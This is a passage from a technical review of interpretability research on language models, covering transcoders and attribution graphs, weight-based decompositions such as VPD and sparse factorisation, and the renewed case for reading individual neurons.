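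*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, extended this to cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The estimate of layer ℓ's MLP output is therefore a sum over the features of layers 1 to ℓ, and training minimises the errors of all layers together. Unlike an L1 penalty, the sparsity penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate.

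Researchers use cross-layer transcoders instead of ordinary ones because dense models often seem to repeat the same features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The result is easier to read, but it can hide real interactions. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer version didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model does the same, the cross-layer account is unfaithful to it.

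### Attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP layer with features produces a replacement model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer test model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on each token. It chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

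Half is too few to treat the two models as interchangeable, and errors accumulate from layer to layer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. This correction is an error node. It affects later nodes, but nothing explains where it comes from.
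2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head distributes its attention exactly as it did in the original model.
3. They also freeze the factors by which the model rescales its vectors.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This is no evidence that it works the same way, because the error nodes fill every gap by construction. The benefit is that all direct effects between features are now linear. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

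A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. An attribution graph is the resulting map, from the tokens of the prompt through the features and error nodes to the output.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

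A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose "Texas" features supply 60% of the input to the answer "Austin", and an error node supplies 40%. The "Texas" features get 70% of their input from the word "Dallas" and 30% from another error node. Then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the errors account for the other 0.58. On one real prompt, the prompt's tokens accounted for a share of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders.

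Ameisen and colleagues also use a "completeness" score, which differs from the ablation score of the same name. It gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features, so higher scores are better. For a prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Researchers then read texts on which the remaining features are active, label the features, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes", which are the boxes in the published diagrams.

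### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The transcoder for this model has 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

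The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote saying "Austin".

To test this account, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude itself, setting the group's activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

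They also ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a set of California features. They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The Sacramento result is the most persuasive because the account predicted that specific answer and the California features came from a different prompt. Damaging the model at random might have stopped it from saying "Austin", but would hardly have made it say "Sacramento". The swap shows that the state features can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on them rather than on the shortcut. Some of the measured effects on other features are weaker evidence because Lindsey and colleagues hold earlier activations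 at chosen values during an intervention, which guarantees that certain direct effects match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The finding does not seem to depend on transcoders or on Claude. Arora and colleagues used neurons as nodes and found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

### Adding attention

With attention frozen, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues admitted that this made some graphs useless. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally", which is true but doesn't explain how the model picked that word.

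Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the choice by splitting up the attention score. If SAEs write the residual streams of the receiving token and the supplying token as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the receiving token, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the supplying token, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Researchers can then list the feature pairs that contribute most. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

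In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in those heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts.

In another case, learned features revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others do so if it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall a banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' input changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

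With transcoders, information can pass from one feature to another through many chains of attention heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. But the effects of features through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied, which is the problem that transcoders were meant to solve. The sum also explains the score of only one pair of tokens, while the attention a token receives depends on the scores of all the competing tokens as well.

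### Errors, split features and single prompts

Error nodes sometimes hide what a researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. They reply that the text was unusual and that larger transcoders make smaller errors, but the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a normalised error of 21.7%. An error node at least makes the gap visible, whereas a transcoder that gets the output right by a different mechanism from the model's gives no sign of the difference.

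Feature splitting is a different problem, in which the learned features are more specific than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that each covered some of the prompts. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which might leave a general feature that covers US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

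Larger transcoders help with one difficulty but make the other, splitting, worse. The researchers currently group related features by hand, which they admit is laborious and probably loses information. They expect hierarchical dictionaries, which would keep both general and specific features, to be a better solution.

Labels can also be wrong. In a study of how Claude adds two-digit numbers, researchers concluded from ordinary text examples that one feature stood for any sum ending in 5. They then checked each feature against all 10,000 possible problems, a complete check that few subjects allow, and found that this one stood only for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

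An attribution graph also describes only one prompt. In principle, transcoders avoid this limit, because the direct weights between features are the same on every prompt. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. These accidental connections, called interference weights, can be large.

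Ameisen and colleagues filter the connections between features by multiplying each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target feature is active. A weight of 5 between two features that never occur together then counts as zero. This made the strongest connections much easier to interpret, but it also removes important connections in which one feature always switches another off, since those two never occur together either. Looking only at features active in addition problems worked better. Most connections among them made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed those for answers ending in 5.

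Better features alone may not solve this. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the same narrow stream. They trained a one-layer transformer so that they could identify its interference weights and measure each one's effect on the output, as a step towards removing them. In the more modest approach of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model writes four or five variants of the original prompt, with the same structure but different content, to help interpret the features in the graph.

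### The method in 2026

Attribution graphs have spread beyond Anthropic. The company released a library for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Neuronpedia now lists SAEs and transcoders from Google DeepMind for its Gemma 3 models, and a collection from Alibaba. Researchers can use these instead of training their own, which is the main upfront expense.

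Researchers are also automating the slow manual work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the nodes of a graph by what affects them and what they affect, then describes each group automatically. Its test cases include the Dallas question. *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a forum post by nuppal (2026), describes replacing both the attention computations and the MLP layers of GPT-2 with transcoders.

Full decomposition is no longer the priority at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes inspecting their activations more urgent. The company still uses SAEs, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that works on averages over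 a whole turn of conversation. Others at the company are reconsidering the premise that neurons are too hard to read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, write that most current tools rely on learned features or other directions in activation space, but argue that the original objections to neurons were overstated.

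## The case for splitting the weights into simple parts

A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces, so it can represent computations that the original layer could not. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that interpretability research should take apart the weights, because the weights and the nonlinear functions carry out the computation, while activations are only its results. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

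The idea first appeared in work on toy networks. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but the researchers expect that the network's weights can still be written as a sum of parts, one of which holds the fact. Removing that part should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

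### A matrix as a sum of pieces

The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix, a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ. It measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount of u. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is the sum of two such pieces:

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] = (1, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, −1)(0, 1)ᵀ

The first piece reads the first coordinate of the input, and the second piece reads the second. On the input (2, 0), the first piece writes (2, 2), while the second reads 0 and contributes nothing, so we can remove it and still get the right output. On the input (2, 3), we need both pieces of W to get the output (5, −1).

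The same matrix also equals (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(1, −1)ᵀ, whose pieces read the sum and the difference of the two coordinates. For the input (2, 0), the sum and the difference are both 2, so the output uses both pieces. The first split uses fewer pieces per input if most inputs have only one nonzero coordinate, and the second does if most inputs point along (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights alone therefore don't determine the best split, so the researchers have to run the model on text to find it.

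### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank-one pieces subcomponents. A matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. The subcomponents should meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded ones, in any combination and either wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
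4. Each one is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is much stricter than asking that the unneeded subcomponents can all be removed together. To see why it matters, take the inputs (2, 0) and (2, 2), which W turns into (2, 2) and (4, 0). We can invent a split with one piece for each input:

P = (1, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ, Q = (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ, and a remainder R that multiplies every input by −1

These add up to W. P alone gives the right answer on (2, 0), and Q alone gives the right answer on (2, 2), so the split seems to need only one piece per input. The trouble appears when we run (2, 0) with P and some of the supposedly unneeded parts:

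| Kept alongside P | Output on (2, 0) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | (2, 2), correct |
| Q and R | (2, 2), correct |
| Q only | (4, 2), wrong |
| R only | (0, 2), wrong |

Q and R can be removed together only because they cancel each other out. A split with one invented piece for every training input would be a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. The third requirement excludes such splits. It should also prevent feature splitting, because extra, overly specific pieces would disturb the output whenever they were left on. It also allows explanations to be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one sentence and another set explains it on a second sentence, the two sets together should still explain the output on both.

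Making every piece rank-one only partly meets the fourth requirement. The researchers noticed that some subcomponents served two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of token positions where the model needs a subcomponent. The penalty for one subcomponent needed at 500 positions is 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, while the penalty for two needed at 250 positions each is about 3,990 in total. Training therefore tends to split a subcomponent that serves two computations.

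### From attributions to an adversary

In the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each part affected the output for each input. They kept the few most important parts and trained those to reproduce the output without the others. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including one part for each feature in the superposition model that Elhage and colleagues built. But each part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts would take as much memory as a thousand copies of it. Braun and colleagues also had to choose in advance how many parts to keep, and gradients can misjudge importance, as Marks and colleagues found with features.

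Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory, and replaced the slopes with actual ablations. A helper network looks at the model's activations and predicts the importance g of each subcomponent, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.6, m is at least 0.6. Training penalises any change in the model's output, and it also penalises every g above 0. The helper network therefore does best when it gives a high g only to subcomponents whose removal would do damage.

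However, random ablations seldom find the worst case. Suppose that 100 subcomponents have a g of 0, and that half of them add 0.1 to the logit of some token while the other half subtract 0.1. Their effects cancel if all of them are kept, and random values of r typically shift the logit by only about 0.3. But keeping only the 50 that add to the logit would raise it by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by almost 150.

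The 2026 study's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for such combinations during training. A second optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, while the main optimiser adjusts the subcomponents and the helper network to limit the error. Training still uses random ablations too, mainly to avoid stalling early on. When the researchers trained a version without the second optimiser, an adversarial search could find ablations that did much more damage than random ones.

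An adversary with no limits would be too strict a test. The 100 small effects in the example above might be ordinary interference from superposition, which does no harm in normal use, rather than a sign of a bad split. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it has to find faults that recur across texts and cannot exploit the noise in a single one. They say they don't know how well a decomposition should withstand the adversary.

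### Splitting a language model

The model in the 2026 study has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large public collection of text, then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Only about 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and the model needs about 205 of these, or 2%, at each token position.

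Those 205 subcomponents reproduce the model only roughly. The prediction loss was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the subcomponents, and 2.94 with only the needed ones. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The third requirement also holds only in part. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary could change the model's output noticeably, with a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and the output was almost unrelated to the original.

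The subcomponents are about as readable as transcoder features, according to a test in which a language model picks the odd one out from a set of text examples. To get this result, the researchers had to ignore importances below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by noting that it hardly affects the prediction loss.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same model, replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD degraded the model's predictions less under three ways of counting the parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer separately. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. In one such comparison, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD by 0.42.

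However, the transcoders did well only under the conditions in which they had trained. Some had trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that earlier transcoders had altered. The loss rose by about 3 when the first kind received altered activations, and the second kind also did badly on the original ones. With VPD, the loss rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 throughout. An exact copy of each layer would work in either setting, so the transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors. This consistency is better evidence for VPD than its initial lead, because it helps show whether the parts do what the original layers do.

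The researchers also tested for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. It always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from the 10,000 above), and the prediction loss hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders given more features used nearly all of them.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. Of the features in a small transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. A match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between two output vectors. But across VPD runs from different random starting points, the similarity between a subcomponent's output vector and its closest counterpart averaged only 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have lacked multiple matches because they had no match at all.

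That low agreement also raises doubts about whether VPD finds the model's own parts. Ordinary transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81 on the same measure, and cross-layer ones scored 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that agreement between runs matters less than whether each decomposition is true to the model. They may be right, but then a subcomponent from one run is a useful way to describe the model and not necessarily the only correct one.

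### Attention spread over several heads

VPD treats attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices. The query matrix of a layer stacks the queries of all its heads, so a single subcomponent can act in several heads at once. If each query subcomponent reads along v and writes u, and each key subcomponent reads along v′ and writes u′, the attention score in one head is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (v · x)(u · u′)(v′ · y)

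Here x is the vector of the token receiving information, y is the vector of the token supplying it, and u and u′ are that head's parts. The model also rotates u and u′ according to the distance between the tokens, so a pair can matter more when the tokens are close together. Kamath and colleagues had broken attention scores into pairs of features, but these pairs come from the weights.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on nearly every token. The pair contributes most to the attention score for tokens just before the current one. One head in this layer looks like a standard "previous token head", with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but the pair acts in other heads as well. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other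 query subcomponents had no noticeable effect. Studying this layer one head at a time would have made one shared mechanism look like several separate behaviours.

The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. That pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, over a range that varies between heads. A more specialised pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", though sometimes to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

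### Why the model writes "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues left the subcomponents unchanged and trained new importances, looking for the smallest set of subcomponents that kept "her" likely under both random and adversarial ablation. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent directly affected the others, and drew the results as an attribution graph.

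The graph has 150 subcomponents, and its two strongest routes are easy to follow. In one, MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the princess's gender to the word "lost". Ablating the subcomponent that delivers this information changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the other route, MLP subcomponents respond to "lost" as a verb and make pronouns such as "her" more likely.

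When the researchers repeated the search with neither the adversary nor random ablations, they found only six subcomponents, which follow almost exactly the same two routes. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's, and still produced "her" when "lady" replaced "princess" in the prompt. But when the adversary could choose which of the remaining subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The researchers conclude that the six are enough to produce "her" but leave out most of what suppresses competing predictions, and they suspect that many circuits found by other methods have the same gap.

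The case also suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default and that information from "princess" overrides this. The six-part circuit for "The prince lost" uses subcomponents that respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". The researchers did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents, so they have only a partial account of even this five-word sentence.

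### Cost and open problems

VPD takes a lot of compute for such a small model. The helper network has eight layers and, based on its published dimensions, about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Training used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's own training, and each step needed extra passes for the adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually requires retuning several settings and that larger models will probably need larger helper networks. They describe scaling up as future work.

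The helper network's choice of subcomponents can also carry information about the right output, because the helper reads the whole text before choosing. The researchers warn that a decomposition could therefore score almost perfectly without capturing the model's computation, so they give more weight to the adversarial test than to how well the chosen subcomponents perform alone.

Nobody could calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone. Researchers would need to describe how subcomponents interact inside the nonlinear functions, which the team has only begun to study. There is also no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, so the team used the rank-one form and the penalty on frequent use as stand-ins, which worked well enough. The team edited one subcomponent by hand to change which emoticon the model predicts, but it chose an example that looked easy.

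### A cheaper factorisation

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, split the weights without a helper network or an adversary. They approximate each matrix W by a product AB in which both A and B contain many zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit, as in VPD, but the unit reads from only some of the input channels and writes to only some of the output channels. The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

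‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the model's activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. VPD aims for few subcomponents in use on each input. This method aims for few connections per unit, much as Gao and colleagues did, but applies the idea to a model that has already been trained.

In a test on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough for a close approximation, while transcoders needed about a million. At equal prediction loss, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified VPD on all four tasks. Part of this advantage comes from the choice to count connections, since transcoders and VPD don't try to limit how many each unit has. The original VPD didn't match the model's predictions closely enough to be included in the circuit comparison. Because VPD needs so much tuning, this is stronger evidence of how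 hard the method is to use than of what it can achieve.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse factors. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss came to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. This used less than 1% as many tokens as training that model, not counting the tokens used to train GPT-2 itself. But after the further training, the factors no longer simply approximate GPT-2's weights, so a circuit in the new model may differ from the one in the original.

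The largest model they tested was Qwen3.5-27B, in which they replaced a single matrix. They acknowledge that the units may change with the sample of activations, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed. The method also doesn't require a unit to stand for only one thing. Of the six highly ranked units they examined from a circuit that compares numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two responded to syntax or names.

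## The case for reading a model's own neurons

Transcoders and weight decompositions require researchers to fit something new to the model and then check that it does what the model does. A model's own neurons need no fitting and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers mostly gave up on them because so many seemed polysemantic, but in 2026 groups at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this was premature. In their view, an ordinary dense model already uses only a few neurons for each job, and most of those neurons are interpretable when examined in the right way.

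### Before and after the down projection

Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Like most recent language models, it has gated MLP layers. Each neuron reads the residual stream x along two directions, g and u, and computes its activation as

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. It multiplies a number by a fraction that is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. The first factor therefore opens or closes the neuron like a gate, and the second largely determines the strength and sign of its response. The neuron then adds h × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. This last step, the down projection, turns each layer's 14,336 activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

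Earlier comparisons between features and neurons often treated the 4,096 outputs of the down projection as the neurons. If only one neuron matters for a task, a circuit needs just one node before the down projection. The down projection spreads that neuron's contribution over all 4,096 coordinates and mixes it with contributions from every other active neuron, so a circuit built from these coordinates needs a great many of them to capture what the one neuron did.

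On the subject-verb agreement test that Marks and colleagues used, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. This is probably because the nonlinear function pushes training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons, but not with single output coordinates.

### Scoring neurons with RelP

Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they scored each neuron's effect on the output. Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes. It can be noisy in deep models, and here it took ten backward passes.

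The replacement, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It fixes three quantities at their values on the current input: the attention patterns, the factors by which the model rescales its vectors, and the fraction of its input that SiLU lets through. Where the model multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, as a gated neuron does, RelP also halves the gradient with respect to each. Ameisen and colleagues fix some of the same quantities in their local replacement models, but RelP needs no transcoder, and the final ablation tests run on the original model.

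An example shows what the halving is for. Let g · x be 2 and u · x be 3. SiLU lets through about 88% of the 2, which is 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each factor by its slope should tell us how much of the 5.28 it accounts for:

| Method | Credit to the gate | Credit to the other factor | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary slopes | 6.55 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| RelP | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

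Credit assigned with ordinary gradients adds up to more than twice the amount to be explained, and the excess can grow through dozens of layers. RelP keeps the total the same from one layer to the next.

With this method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each type of agreement and tested them on 40 other pairs. Neurons also did well when the method used only the original sentences, without their singular or plural counterparts. This matters for wider use because most behaviours have no clear opposite to compare against.

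The circuits are more complex than the figure of 200 suggests. They contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how attention carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb. When the researchers also pruned connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the circuit that exceeded 80% faithfulness had about 100,000 edges, too many to follow by hand.

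### The Dallas question in neurons

The team also traced how the chat version of the same model answers 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, RelP found 257 important neurons, not counting 12 that the researchers excluded by hand. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, written by a language model in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

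The match is striking, since both the model and the kind of node are different. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for, and the group names fit some of the neurons only loosely. According to the descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth, the "state" group, did not change the top answer, so the evidence for that step is weaker.

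A test on all 50 questions is more convincing because it leaves less room for choosing favourable cases. The researchers varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value. For most questions, changing the activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as we would expect if the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital.

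### Two old examples, reread

Small circuits would be of limited use if each neuron in them were an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argues that very few neurons are arbitrary mixtures, in an essay Cammarata calls a working hypothesis. The essay begins with the two examples from InceptionV1 that had convinced much of the field otherwise.

In one of them, the network seemed to store a car signal in "dog" neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The journalist 高 (2026) describes the new explanation in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars seen from the front, and feed circuits for both cars and dogs. Researchers had misread these neurons partly because they relied on synthetic images designed to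 excite each neuron as much as possible. The training set has far more dogs than cars, so these images drifted towards dogs.

The other example is the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the new interpretation, it detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces and jets of flame also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation.

Losing the car example seriously weakens the case for superposition, because it was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In* and Cammarata knows of no other published example. Superposition may still occur elsewhere. The toy models still show that it can be a good strategy, at least when features are rare.

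### Retraining the old network

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and in the new version 99% to 100% were. This is good evidence that the old architecture caused much of the difficulty. If a shortage of neurons had been the cause, the new version should have been similarly hard to interpret, because it had the same number of neurons.

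Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. 高 describes a more extreme experiment that cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. None of the ten neurons combined unrelated things. One, for example, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

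This second result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. Curves appear in almost every photograph, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did not use superposition for features that were active most of the time. A better test would shrink a layer with rarely active features, such as those for particular people's names in a language model.

### Neurons that grow branches

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing during training, extends to something related, and then extends again. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

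The worry is that people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things once they know both ends. Following a neuron through training is a fairer check, because the middle link has to appear at the right time. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held in every case examined so far. But a neuron whose history makes sense can still be ambiguous, since we can't tell from its activation alone whether the text contained "diy" or the full phrase.

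### What counts as one job

The essay's best-known figure is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, which also suggest that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools and an older model.

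A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A gated neuron adds w to the residual stream when it is positive and subtracts w when it is negative, so the two signs can have different effects. Counting them separately is reasonable, but it makes the result look better, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. Older studies might have called that neuron polysemantic.

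Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too precisely, and says it is in the essay mainly because early readers wanted a number. The figure depends heavily on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Errors in the tools can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. One tool reported that the *Titanic* neuron responded to several unrelated things, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the text before each activation.

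*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the answer depends on how jobs are counted. Its language-model agents break down what activates a neuron into simple conditions and group these by meaning. One version of the system found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This need not contradict the 90%, because five related groups could be one job by Cammarata's standard, but it makes "one job" a less informative description than it sounds.

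Outside researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because even a description of every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

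### Measuring neurons in a larger model

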